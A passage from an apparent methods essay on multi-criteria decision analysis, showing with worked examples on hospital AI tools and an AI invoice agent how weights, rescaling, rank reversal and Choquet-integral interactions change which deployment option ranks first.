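The equal weights partly cause the disagreement over the three tools. The next table adds two other sets of weights and gives the winner under each method, using v = 0.5 for VIKOR and the simplest preference function for PROMETHEE.

| Weight of accuracy | Weight of each other criterion | Weighted sum | TOPSIS | VIKOR | PROMETHEE |
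|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.15 | A | A | A | A |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | A | B | B | C |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | C | C | C | C |

A hospital that gives accuracy most of the weight, or very little, can use any of the four methods here. The choice of method matters when the weights are more even, because a tool's weaknesses then affect its overall rank more.

Olabanjo and Honenberger test changes in the weights under every method, which can reveal more than testing them under one. Suppose an analyst in the example varies the weight of accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other criteria. Under the weighted sum, Tool C wins until the weight of accuracy reaches about 0.21, then Tool A wins, and Tool B never does. An analyst who ran only this test would conclude that the choice was between A and C, although two other methods put B first at equal weights.

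Rescaling the scores can change the winner even within the weighted sum. Many programs set the ends of each scale at the best and worst scores among the listed options, as does standard VIKOR. The three tools range from 20 to 95 on accuracy but only from 75 to 90 on fairness. If the software rescales both ranges to 0–100 and keeps the equal weights, the weighted sum becomes 75 for C, 58.3 for A and 35.8 for B.

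The equal weights now make 15 points of fairness worth as much as 75 points of accuracy, an error that swing weighting prevents. When two programs apply the same weights to different ranges, the result can be mistaken for a disagreement between methods. Before comparing methods, an analyst should make sure they all use the same end points, or adjust the weights whenever the end points change.

### The decision-making paradox

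*Development in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Research* (Zlaugotne and Gusca, 2026) puts the number of MCDA methods at more than 200. A hospital might want one that is easy to explain, needs few judgements from busy doctors and treats weak points suitably. Choosing a method is itself a decision with several criteria, so the hospital needs a method for choosing a method. This problem is known as the decision-making paradox.

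*Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Danielson, 2026) ranks popular methods on six measures of visibility and use: web presence, academic mentions, number of publications, citations, academic applications, and use in industry and the public sector. This ranking can help a hospital find software and people who know how to run it, but a method's popularity is irrelevant to whether the hospital would accept a 60-point shortfall on transparency.

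Another approach filters the methods instead of ranking them. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) records the properties of each method in a table, describes the decision in the same terms, and applies rules that return a subset of suitable methods. Filtering uses no weights, which avoids part of the paradox. It may still leave several candidates, and someone has to decide which properties matter.

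A measurable result could also settle the choice of method. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes earlier research that used MCDA to combine several explanations of an AI model's output into one. The researchers compared eight MCDA methods with procedures for merging rankings, and TOPSIS and the weighted sum performed best for that purpose. They could test the methods because they could measure how good the combined explanation was. A hospital deciding how much transparency to give up for accuracy has no such measure, since the right trade-off depends on what it values.

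The most promising way out of the paradox is to start from those values. *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025) says that MCDA aims at recommendations consistent with the decision-maker's preferences. The hospital can therefore choose a method by considering a few concrete cases. For example, its doctors and managers could compare Tool A with Tool B directly, without seeing any totals. If they still prefer A after discussing its poor transparency, TOPSIS and VIKOR with v = 0.5 misrepresent their preferences. If they think a 5-point difference in fairness is too small to matter, PROMETHEE with the simplest preference function also misrepresents them.

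Such questions don't remove every uncertainty, since people may answer inconsistently and two methods may both fit their answers. But they make the choice of method more a matter of stating what the hospital wants than of finding the most accurate method. Luo and colleagues therefore leave the choice of method and its parameters to people, even where a machine calculates the ranking.

### Pooling the rankings

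Some researchers respond to the paradox by combining the results of many methods. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* does this for techniques that explain the predictions of AI models. It first keeps only the techniques that meet the user's requirements, such as the type of data they can handle. It then ranks these with ten MCDA methods: ARAS, CODAS, EDAS, MABAC, MARCOS, PROMETHEE II, TOPSIS, VIKOR, WASPAS and the weighted sum.

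Users can set the weights directly or through pairwise comparisons. They can also calculate them with CRITIC, which gives a criterion more weight the more the options differ on it and the less it correlates with the other criteria. CRITIC uses only the table of scores, so its weights don't reflect anyone's preferences.

Finally, a Borda count combines the ten rankings. Usually, the last of m options in a ranking gets 0 points, the second-to-last gets 1, and so on up to m − 1 for the first. The option with the most points in total wins. The study applied the procedure to real tasks and tested its sensitivity. In one case, LIME, which explains a single prediction by approximating the model's behaviour near it, won 98.5 per cent of the tests. In another, Tree SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it, won 94.3 per cent.

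Pooling is useful because an option that does well under several methods is less likely to owe its success to a peculiarity of one of them. Pooling also makes it harder for an analyst to report only the method that favours a preferred supplier, if the analyst fixes the list of methods in advance.

The weakness shows when the hospital pools the rankings of its three tools. At equal weights, the results are as follows.

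| Method | Order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| TOPSIS | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| VIKOR | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PROMETHEE | C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Tools A and B tie. If the analyst adds AHP, and the hospital's pairwise comparisons match the ratios between the existing scores, AHP gives the same order as the weighted sum and A wins by 7 points to 6. If the analyst instead adds a second distance-based method that agrees with TOPSIS, B wins by 7 to 6. Neither method adds new information about the tools or what the hospital wants.

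Several of the ten methods in the 2025 study overlap in this way. ARAS divides each option's weighted sum by that of an ideal option. MARCOS compares each weighted sum with those of an ideal and an anti-ideal option. MABAC subtracts the same reference amount from every option on each criterion. These steps adjust every option's total in the same way, so they cannot change the order. ARAS, MARCOS and MABAC therefore rank options by a weighted sum, just as the weighted sum method does, but the four methods scale the scores differently beforehand, so their rankings may differ. WASPAS mixes a weighted sum with a weighted product.

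On the hospital's fixed scale, all four additive methods rank A first, B second and C third. Pooling these rankings with those from TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE gives A 11 points, B 8 and C 2. The additive methods all assume that strength on one criterion can fully make up for weakness on another, so A's apparently clear win comes from counting that assumption four times.

The ten methods also share their inputs. If a supplier has exaggerated Tool A's accuracy, every method receives the same inflated score, and if the criteria omit something important, all ten methods omit it. The figures of 98.5 and 94.3 per cent are evidence that the winners were stable within the study's own tests. But the methods' agreement would count as independent evidence only if they would make different mistakes, which these figures can't show.

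A Borda count also discards the margins between tools. Tool A beats Tool B by only 1.25 points out of 100 under the weighted sum, but it would get the same one extra Borda point if it won by 50. An analyst who publishes the separate rankings keeps more information, including the fact that the choice between A and B depends on how the hospital views weak points.

### Interaction between criteria and time for review

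None of the five methods, in its standard form, lets a hospital specify a preference interaction. The weighted sum and AHP are additive, and for a fixed list of options, PROMETHEE's overall net flow is a weighted sum of the flows on each criterion. TOPSIS and VIKOR are not additive, so their trade-off between two criteria can change with the level of a third, but the formula determines how it changes, and the change can be the opposite of what the hospital wants.

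Suppose the hospital's doctors can use extra accuracy well only when they can see the reasons for a tool's results. The hospital will then pay more for accuracy in a transparent tool but choose the cheaper of two opaque ones. It compares four more tools, all with a fairness score of 100, again using equal weights, v = 0.5 and fixed end points.

| Tool | Accuracy | Cost | Transparency | VIKOR's Q |
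|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90 | 40 | 100 | 0.14 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 100 | 0.02 |
| F | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.98 |
| G | 70 | 55 | 0 | 1.00 |

The hospital prefers D to E and G to F. VIKOR reverses both preferences. Among the transparent tools, the largest shortfall is on cost, so VIKOR ranks the more expensive tool lower. Both opaque tools have their largest shortfall on transparency, and VIKOR ranks the more accurate one higher because its total shortfall is smaller.

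The study by Olabanjo and Honenberger also has no criterion for oversight capacity. Transparency is related, since a doctor may check a result faster when the tool gives reasons for it, but somebody still needs time to do the checking. If a hospital takes 600 scans a day and each check lasts four minutes, a radiologist with eight hours available can check 120 of them, or 20 per cent. Explanations that halved the time for each check would raise this to 40 per cent, leaving 360 scans unchecked.

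The best tool can also depend on how a hospital uses it. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* reports a study of two cancer-screening algorithms cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The algorithm with better performance metrics was less safe for clinical use under the strictest safety requirement. The researchers' framework separates results that doctors can trust from a "Gray Zone" of cases that need human review.

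A single accuracy score for each algorithm can't show this reversal. The hospital would have to score complete deployment options, each combining an algorithm, a safety requirement and a plan for reviewing uncertain cases. The size of the gray zone would then affect both safety and the radiologists' workload.

Broader criteria could at least make that workload visible. Medical Economics (2026) describes a framework that divides the value of a hospital's AI tools into patient care, staff experience, operations, economic impact, and education and research. Taylor, who spoke for the framework, said that hospitals tend to measure cost because it is the easiest to measure. Radiologists' time could come under staff experience or operations, but the analyst would still need to estimate it for the hospital's actual number of scans.

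## Three ways to deploy one agent, ranked with and without interaction

None of the five methods in the hospital study lets an organisation specify how its criteria interact. An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. A firm wants an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices and can deploy the same model in three ways. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on three criteria.

| Option | What the agent does | Capability gain | Safeguards | Oversight capacity |
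|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Checks, disputes and pays all invoices; staff read a small sample afterwards | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Medium | Pays routine invoices and passes the rest to staff | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Narrow | Prepares payments; staff check nearly all of them first | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The firm decided what 0 and 1 mean on each criterion before it listed the options, and it scored each option as a package. Wide's low score for oversight therefore already reflects how many payments staff would have to check.

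### The weighted sum

The firm gives capability a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria 0.3 each. Wide's total is:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635

Narrow gets 0.620 and Medium 0.600, so Wide comes first, but a small change in the weights can put Narrow ahead. If the firm moves 0.012 of weight from capability to oversight, Wide and Narrow tie at about 0.627, and any larger move puts Narrow first. Hardly anyone can judge the weights precisely enough to say whether capability should get 0.40 or 0.38.

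TOPSIS, which ranks options by their closeness to an ideal point, gives the same order in its usual form: 0.534 for Wide, 0.466 for Narrow and 0.465 for Medium. If the analyst instead sets the ideal point at 1 and the anti-ideal point at 0 on every criterion, Wide still leads with 0.625, but Medium moves into second with 0.600, ahead of Narrow with 0.572.

### Rescaling the scores

The ranking changes if the firm's software keeps the weights but rescales each criterion so that the worst listed option gets 0 and the best gets 1.

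| Option | Capability gain | Safeguards | Oversight capacity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Medium | 0.417 | 0 | 0.538 | 0.328 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 |

Narrow now ranks first by a wide margin. The three options differ by only 0.10 on safeguards, but rescaling stretches that gap to the full length of the scale. This has the same effect on the ranking as weighting the original scores by about 0.16 for capability, 0.73 for safeguards and 0.11 for oversight. The software has therefore ranked the options mainly on safeguards, where they hardly differ, even though the firm said capability mattered most.

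To keep the original order, the analyst has to multiply each weight by the range of scores on its criterion. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.52, 0.06 and 0.42, and Wide ranks first again. Swing weighting produces weights of this kind.

Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, Old, an earlier version of the agent with weak filters and incomplete logs. It scores 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, so each of the other three dominates it. On the firm's fixed scale, Old gets 0.24 and the other totals stay the same. If the software rescales the scores of all four options, Wide gets 0.661, Narrow 0.631, Medium 0.596 and Old 0.

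Adding Old, an option nobody would choose, has put Wide ahead of Narrow. Narrow's lead of 0.10 over Wide on safeguards used to span the whole range and was worth 0.30. Old has extended the range to 0.50, so the same lead is now worth only 0.06. That loss of 0.24 is more than Narrow's previous overall lead of 0.20.

This is rank reversal, in which the order of two options changes when a third joins or leaves the list, although nothing about the two has changed. People can also use it to manipulate a ranking. A manager who favours Wide could add Old to the list to help Wide rank higher, and say it was for completeness.

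Adding Old also causes a reversal in the usual form of TOPSIS. Medium rises to 0.558 and passes Narrow, at 0.538, while Wide stays first. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) cites earlier work by Kong that traced such reversals to the scaling and the ideal points, both of which depend on the listed options. The remedy it describes is to fix the ideal and anti-ideal points in advance and use a scaling that new options cannot affect.

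### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

Most research on rank reversal concerns AHP, Thomas Saaty's method of pairwise comparisons. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 articles published between 1980 and 2015, of which 99 dealt with AHP and only three with TOPSIS.

In the original version of AHP, the distributive mode, the analyst divides each option's score on a criterion by the total of all the options' scores on that criterion, so adding an option changes the totals. Belton and Gear started the debate in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983). According to Schoner's *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (1991), they produced the first reversal by adding a copy of the preferred option.

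The same thing can happen in the invoice example. Suppose the firm's pairwise comparisons match the ratios between its scores. The distributive mode then gives Narrow 0.3385, Wide 0.3376 and Medium 0.3239. If a second supplier offers an exact copy of Narrow, Wide moves into first place with 0.266, while Narrow and its copy get 0.245 each and Medium gets 0.244. The copy takes a large share of the safeguards and oversight points, where Narrow is strong, but a much smaller share of the capability points, where Wide is strong.

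Schoner shows that a reversal does not require a copy. In his example, A and B tie with total scores of 0.5 across two equally important criteria. He then adds C, which B dominates, without changing how A compares with B on either criterion. The new totals are 23/60 for A, 21/60 for B and 16/60 for C, so A beats B.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of by the total. Saaty later offered a similar procedure, the ideal mode. Adding copies or dominated options can't change the ranking of the existing options under this approach, because they never raise the highest score. However, Saaty and Luis Vargas objected in 1984 that Belton and Gear's version could also reverse rankings, as the invoice example shows. Before any addition, the ideal mode gives Narrow 0.747 and Wide 0.740. The firm then considers Offline, an agent that works only on copies of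 invoices and scores 0.05, 1.00 and 0.90. Offline comes last with 0.621, but it raises the highest score for safeguards from 0.70 to 1.00. As a result, Wide now leads Narrow by 0.663 to 0.657.

As Aires and Ferreira recount, Belton and Gear replied that the critics had misread their proposal, which also changes the weights. The arithmetic here supports their reply, since Narrow moves back ahead of Wide if the analyst raises the weight of safeguards in proportion to the new maximum, from 0.30 to about 0.43 before rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Offline, however, now narrowly beats both. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also proposes linking the scaling to the weights to avoid reversals.

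Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, disputes the original evidence, using simulations to argue that AHP's results are estimates with a margin of error and that examples treating them as exact prove nothing. Errors of judgement can swap two options with nearly equal scores, but they don't explain Schoner's example, which assumes perfectly consistent comparisons and reverses the order by arithmetic alone.

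AHP can even change the order when the list of options stays the same. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, use a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs. In NASA's manual, each judgment of "more important" counted as a 2. Mazurek and Calvo replaced the 2 with a 6 for six of the features, without changing the direction of any preference. A room table then overtook trash removal for third place. Their original weights were almost equal, at 0.1615 and 0.1632, and the geometric mean, another way of calculating the weights, ties them whatever number the analyst uses. The example therefore shows mainly that AHP's standard calculation can rank one option above another because of an arbitrary number.

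### The defence of rank reversal

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls AHP's rankings arbitrary. Saaty replied over the years that an option's value can legitimately depend on what else is available. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, offers a test for choosing between AHP's distributive and ideal modes. A buyer should use the distributive mode if learning that a low-ranked option performs worse than they had thought would make them willing to pay more for the top-ranked one. For example, someone who wants a car that performs well should use the ideal mode, while someone who wants a car that stands out among those of co-workers or neighbours should use the distributive mode.

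The car example is a weak defence of scoring options against one another. The buyer wants a car that stands out from the ones other people have bought, but the distributive mode compares it with the others on the buyer's own list. A firm that wants to process invoices faster than its competitors has a similar aim. It could add a criterion for its lead over them, and that score would not depend on whether Old was on the list. Some defenders of AHP used scarcity to explain why a copy makes an option less valuable, and Schoner suggests adding a criterion for that too.

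A better argument is that a new option can bring new information. Schoner discusses a well-known example in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak, although he would prefer salmon from a good cook. When the waiter mentions that frogs' legs are available, the diner infers that the chef is skilled and switches to salmon. Schoner accepts this reversal and adds a test in which the kitchen runs out of frogs' legs. The diner will still want salmon, because he now believes the chef is skilled.

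The reversal caused by Old fails that test. When the firm deletes Old, the rescaled weighted sum puts Narrow first again, so the firm had learned nothing about Narrow or Wide. If a trial of Old had instead revealed that the agent's logs omit some payments, the firm would have lowered Wide's oversight score and kept it lower after deleting Old.

Saaty also argues that the weights depend on the options. In his example, a family compares three houses by price and remodelling cost. The prices total $1,000,000 and the remodelling costs total $300,000, so after the analyst divides each cost by its total, price needs a weight 10/3 times as large. He is right, but this supports his critics. If the family adds a fourth house and the analyst updates the weights to match the new totals, the weighted sum still ranks the houses by total dollars, so no two of them can swap places. Reversals come from rescaling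 the costs while keeping the old weights.

*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal is undesirable but doesn't invalidate AHP, and that people need to identify the situations in which the method is suitable. It isn't suitable for the invoice decision. The firm wants to know how much useful work each option does and how safely, and neither depends on the other options in the table, so the firm should keep its fixed scale.

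### An option that no weights can select

Medium came last in some of the weighted sums so far, and no set of non-negative weights can put it first.

Let the weights of capability, safeguards and oversight be w₁, w₂ and w₃. Medium's lead over Wide is:

(0.60 − 0.95)w₁ + (0.60 − 0.60)w₂ + (0.60 − 0.25)w₃ = 0.35(w₃ − w₁)

Medium therefore beats Wide only if w₃ is greater than w₁, which means that oversight has to outweigh capability. Medium's lead over Narrow is:

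0.25w₁ − 0.10w₂ − 0.30w₃

This is positive only if w₁ exceeds 0.4w₂ + 1.2w₃. Since no weight is negative, capability must have more weight than oversight. The two requirements contradict each other, so Medium always loses to at least one of the other two options.

Geometry also explains why Medium can never rank first under a weighted sum. Adding 44 per cent of each of Wide's scores to 56 per cent of Narrow's score on the same criterion gives an imaginary option with scores of 0.614, 0.656 and 0.614, which beats Medium on every criterion. The weighted sum for this mixture always lies between those for Wide and Narrow, so at least one of them must also beat Medium, even though neither dominates it alone.

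Rescaling never helped Medium for the same reason. Stretching or shifting a criterion's scale has the same effect on the order as changing its weight, and no choice of weights helps Medium. Aires and Ferreira report a related result by Salo and Hämäläinen for AHP: an option can become the best after others are added or removed, provided no mixture of the other options dominates it.

TOPSIS with fixed ideal points isn't a weighted sum and can rank Medium first, though only by a small margin. With weights of 0.375, 0.300 and 0.325, Medium scores 0.600, Wide 0.599 and Narrow 0.594.

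The firm could reasonably prefer Medium because it thinks an agent's extra work is valuable only if staff can check it, and that extra checking is of little use when the agent does little. Its managers could then discuss weights at length without finding any that express their view.

### The fuzzy measure

A fuzzy measure gives a weight to every group of criteria, not only to each criterion separately. Halkiewicz (2025), in *NA-DiD*, a paper on evaluating policies, lists the usual conditions. The empty group has a weight of 0, the group of all criteria has a weight of 1, and adding a criterion to a group never reduces its weight. Suppose the firm uses these values:

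| Group of criteria | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Capability | 0.10 |
| Safeguards | 0.25 |
| Oversight | 0.15 |
| Capability and safeguards | 0.55 |
| Capability and oversight | 0.65 |
| Safeguards and oversight | 0.30 |
| All three | 1 |

Each weight is the value of an imaginary option that scores 1 on the criteria in the group and 0 on the others. An agent with perfect capability but no safeguards or oversight would be worth 0.10. One with perfect capability and oversight but no safeguards would be worth 0.65, much more than 0.25, the sum of the separate weights for capability and oversight.

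The Shapley weight of a criterion is its average contribution over all the orders in which the criteria could join the group. Capability contributes 0.10 if it joins first and 0.70 if it joins last. If it joins second, it contributes 0.30 after safeguards or 0.50 after oversight. Of the six possible orders, capability joins first in two, last in two, second after safeguards in one and second after oversight in one, so its average is 0.40. The Shapley weights of safeguards and oversight are both 0.30, so all three match the firm's original weights.

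The interaction index measures how much more, or less, two criteria are worth together than separately. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) credits Murofushi and Soneda with the index for pairs and Grabisch with its extension to larger groups. With three criteria, it is the average of two differences. For capability and oversight, they are:

- without safeguards: 0.65 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.40
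- with safeguards: 1 − 0.55 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.40

The index for this pair is therefore 0.4. By the same calculation, it is 0.2 for capability and safeguards and −0.1 for safeguards and oversight. A positive index means the criteria complement each other, while a negative one means they partly replace each other, as when filters and reviewers would both stop the same duplicate payment.

The firm's measure is two-additive, meaning that its criteria interact only in pairs. According to *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020), the Shapley weights and pairwise indices completely determine such a measure.

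### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral uses a fuzzy measure to combine an option's scores into one value. The analyst puts the scores in ascending order and builds up the value in layers, multiplying each layer by the weight of the criteria that reach it. All three of Wide's scores reach 0.25. Capability and safeguards continue to 0.60, and only capability continues to 0.95. The value is:

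0.25 × 1 + (0.60 − 0.25) × 0.55 + (0.95 − 0.60) × 0.10 = 0.4775

For a two-additive measure, there is an equivalent formula in terms of the Shapley weights φ and the interaction indices I:

value = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + φ₃x₃ − ½ × (sum over pairs of Iᵢⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

The first part is a weighted sum. The second part deducts points for a gap between the scores on two criteria if the criteria interact positively, and adds points if they interact negatively.

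| Option | Weighted sum | Deduction: capability and safeguards | Deduction: capability and oversight | Deduction: safeguards and oversight | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.635 | 0.035 | 0.140 | −0.0175 | 0.478 |
| Medium | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Narrow | 0.620 | 0.035 | 0.110 | −0.010 | 0.485 |

Medium has no gaps, so it keeps its full 0.600 and rises from last place to first. Wide falls to last place, mainly because its capability far exceeds its oversight.

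Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, which applies Choquet integrals to image recognition, use a third form that is easier to interpret. With the firm's numbers, an option's value is the sum of:

- 0.10 × capability, 0.15 × safeguards and 0.05 × oversight
- 0.4 × the lower of capability and oversight
- 0.2 × the lower of capability and safeguards
- 0.1 × the higher of safeguards and oversight

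The firm can read this list and decide whether it agrees, for example, that 40 per cent of the value depends on the lower of capability and oversight.

Monotonicity requires that improving an option on one criterion never lowers its value. It holds here because no coefficient in the list is negative. Equivalently, each criterion's Shapley weight must be at least half the sum of the absolute values of its interaction indices. The weight and half-sum are 0.4 and 0.3 for capability, 0.3 and 0.15 for safeguards, and 0.3 and 0.25 for oversight. If the firm raised the index for capability and oversight from 0.4 to 0.6, oversight would need a weight of at least 0.35, but its weight is only 0.30. Extra oversight would then lower the value of any option whose oversight score is above its capability score but below its safeguards score.

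### How strong the interaction has to be

The firm may be confident that capability and oversight complement each other but much less sure that the index is 0.4. Its analyst can multiply all three indices by the same factor, vary that factor, and see when the ranking changes.

| Strength of the interactions | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | Wide, Narrow, Medium |
| 15% to 22% | Wide, Medium, Narrow |
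| 22% to 67% | Medium, Wide, Narrow |
| Above 67% | Medium, Narrow, Wide |

Medium takes first place once the interactions reach about 22 per cent of full strength, when the three indices are only about 0.09, 0.04 and −0.02. If the firm sets the other two interactions to zero, any index above 0.10 for capability and oversight is enough to put Medium first, up to the limit set by monotonicity.

With the interactions at full strength, Medium wins under all permissible weights, even though no weights make it win without interaction. Monotonicity requires Shapley weights of at least 0.30 for capability, 0.15 for safeguards and 0.25 for oversight. Within those limits, Wide's value can't exceed 0.565 and Narrow's can't exceed 0.570, while Medium always gets 0.600. The firm's managers therefore don't need to settle whether capability deserves 0.40 or 0.38 before choosing an option.

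The interactions also change how much each improvement raises an option's score. Under the weighted sum, an extra 0.05 of capability adds 0.020 to any option's score, and an extra 0.05 of oversight adds 0.015. Under the Choquet integral, the same capability gain adds only 0.005 to Wide's score but 0.035 to Narrow's, and the same oversight gain adds 0.0225 to Wide's and 0.0075 to Narrow's. If the firm could make only one of these improvements to Wide, it should improve oversight by hiring reviewers.

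However, keeping the Shapley weights fixed while adding interactions affects the ranking. The formula deducts points for a gap in either direction, so Narrow loses 0.110 because its oversight exceeds its capability. If the firm objected only to capability that exceeds oversight, it could keep the weighted sum and deduct 0.2 times that excess. Wide would then fall to 0.495, but Narrow would keep its 0.620 and win.

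A Choquet integral can also represent this one-sided objection, with an interaction index of 0.2 for capability and oversight, no other interactions, and Shapley weights of 0.3 for capability, 0.3 for safeguards and 0.4 for oversight. The choice between Medium and Narrow thus depends on whether the firm thinks extensive review of a limited agent is partly wasted, or only objects when an agent's capability exceeds its oversight.

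If the firm objects to Wide only because staff check too few payments, its oversight score of 0.25 may already reflect that objection, in which case adding an interaction would count it twice.

### Where the values come from

With three criteria, the firm could set the fuzzy measure directly by judging six imaginary options, such as one with perfect capability and oversight but no safeguards. With n criteria, it would need 2ⁿ − 2 judgements, because only the empty group and the full group have known weights. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) describes this as hardly feasible in practice.

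*An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* (2020) gives the number of free parameters in a two-additive measure as n(n + 1)/2 − 1. The firm would need five judgements instead of six. For the 21 criteria of the self-driving car panel, the number would fall from 2,097,150 to 230, still more than most panels would be willing to provide.

Analysts can also infer the values from people's choices. As *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) explains, the Choquet integral is a linear function of the fuzzy measure, so each stated preference becomes a linear constraint. Suppose the firm keeps its Shapley weights and prefers Medium to Wide. The indices must then satisfy:

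I(capability, safeguards) + 2 × I(capability, oversight) + I(safeguards, oversight) > 0.2

The firm's own indices give 0.9. An index of 0.11 for capability and oversight, with no other interaction, gives 0.22, which also satisfies the condition. Many different values are therefore consistent with a single comparison. Halkiewicz describes three ways to choose among them when there are more data: minimising the squared errors, fitting a regression, or maximising entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond the data.

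Software can learn interactions from many examples with known answers. Kazmierczak and colleagues train their Choquet integrals on labelled images and can test the results on other images. A firm making a one-time choice between deployment options has no labelled examples and must rely on its own judgements.

Those judgements also shouldn't concern the options on the list. If the firm tells its analyst that it prefers Medium to Wide, and the analyst fits the indices to that answer, Medium's higher rank merely repeats what the firm said. The analyst can avoid this circularity by asking the managers to compare imaginary options, such as one with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 and another with 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The first scores higher under the weighted sum, by 0.630 to 0.570, but the second scores higher under the firm's Choquet integral, by 0.555 to 0.495. If the managers choose the first,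 the analyst needs to revise the indices.

### A common scale

Unlike a weighted sum, the Choquet integral compares an option's scores on different criteria with one another. A score of 0.60 for capability must therefore satisfy the firm as much as a score of 0.60 for oversight.

Suppose the firm decides that its capability scores were too generous and lowers them all by 0.25. The differences between the options on each criterion stay the same. Under the weighted sum, each total falls by 0.10 and the order doesn't change. Under the Choquet integral, Wide now scores 0.453, Medium 0.425 and Narrow 0.310. Medium loses first place to Wide because Medium's scores are no longer balanced and the gap between Wide's capability and oversight scores has shrunk.

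Rescaling scores from worst to best is just as disruptive. With the same fuzzy measure, it gives Narrow 0.300, Medium 0.289 and Wide 0.100. On a fixed scale, the Choquet integral is not subject to rank reversal, because an option's value depends only on its own scores.

*Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) treats constructing the scale as a problem alongside choosing the measure. Kazmierczak and colleagues set the ends of each scale at the lowest and highest scores in their training images. They can check whether this leads to accurate predictions, but the firm can't. It could instead describe a few levels in words, such as "just acceptable" and "fully satisfactory", and give each level the same number on every criterion. People may find it hard to say how much review is as satisfactory as a given amount of useful work, and a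 firm that can't say should not use a Choquet integral.

### Tuning the result

An analyst can choose interaction indices to produce the winner they want, which is a reasonable objection to using them. With the same Shapley weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any of the three options can win, depending on the indices.

| Capability and safeguards | Capability and oversight | Safeguards and oversight | Wide | Medium | Narrow |
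|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.485 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.618 | 0.600 | 0.625 |

All three sets of indices satisfy monotonicity, and an analyst could plausibly justify either set of non-zero values. In the second row, filters and reviewers partly replace each other because they catch the same errors. In the third, they complement each other because staff have to investigate what the filters flag. Managers who see only the unchanged weights might miss this important difference.

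The weighted sum has the same problem. Moving slightly more than 0.012 of weight makes Narrow win, and leaving out the interactions sets them all to zero, which excludes Medium in advance. But a weight is easier to understand than an interaction index, so people are more likely to challenge it.

One safeguard is to fix the values before seeing the results. Tanboga (2026) does this in *Multi-Dimensional Composite Endpoint Analysis via the Choquet Integral*, a simulation study of heart trials. His method combines six outcomes for each patient, such as survival and repeated events, using a two-additive measure with four small interactions between −0.05 and 0.03. He froze all the parameters before examining the results and included scenarios in which he expected the method to do badly. He also tried 15 combinations of weights and interactions. When the simulated treatment had no effect, the method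 wrongly detected one in 5 to 7 per cent of trials, close to the intended 5 per cent. In a scenario with a real effect, it detected this in 83 per cent of trials with the interactions and 76 per cent without them.

Freezing the parameters is less effective for the firm because its managers already know the three options and may have a favourite. They could ask staff who haven't seen the options to make the comparisons from which the analyst derives the indices, and hold back some of the answers to test the result. The firm could also publish the interaction strength at which the top-ranked option changes. Anyone who objects to Medium would then know they have to argue that the interactions are below about 22 per cent of their stated values or follow a different pattern.

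## Expert weights in studies of AI adoption and trustworthiness

The firm in the invoice example chose its own weights. Organisations that find this difficult can ask a panel of experts for weights, as several studies of AI adoption and trustworthiness have done. The meaning of those weights depends on the question the experts answered, and the experts in these studies were usually not choosing between deployment options.

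### Pairwise comparisons in AHP

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) asks people to compare two criteria at a time. An answer of 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately greater importance, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme, and the even numbers lie in between. If capability gain gets a 3 against safeguards, safeguards get 1/3 against capability gain. Suppose the invoice firm gives these answers:

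| | Capability gain | Safeguards | Oversight capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Oversight capacity | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The analyst treats the table as a matrix A and looks for weights w that satisfy:

Aw = λw

Here λ is the largest number for which a solution exists, and w is the principal eigenvector, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1. The firm's weights are 0.625 for capability, 0.238 for safeguards and 0.136 for oversight.

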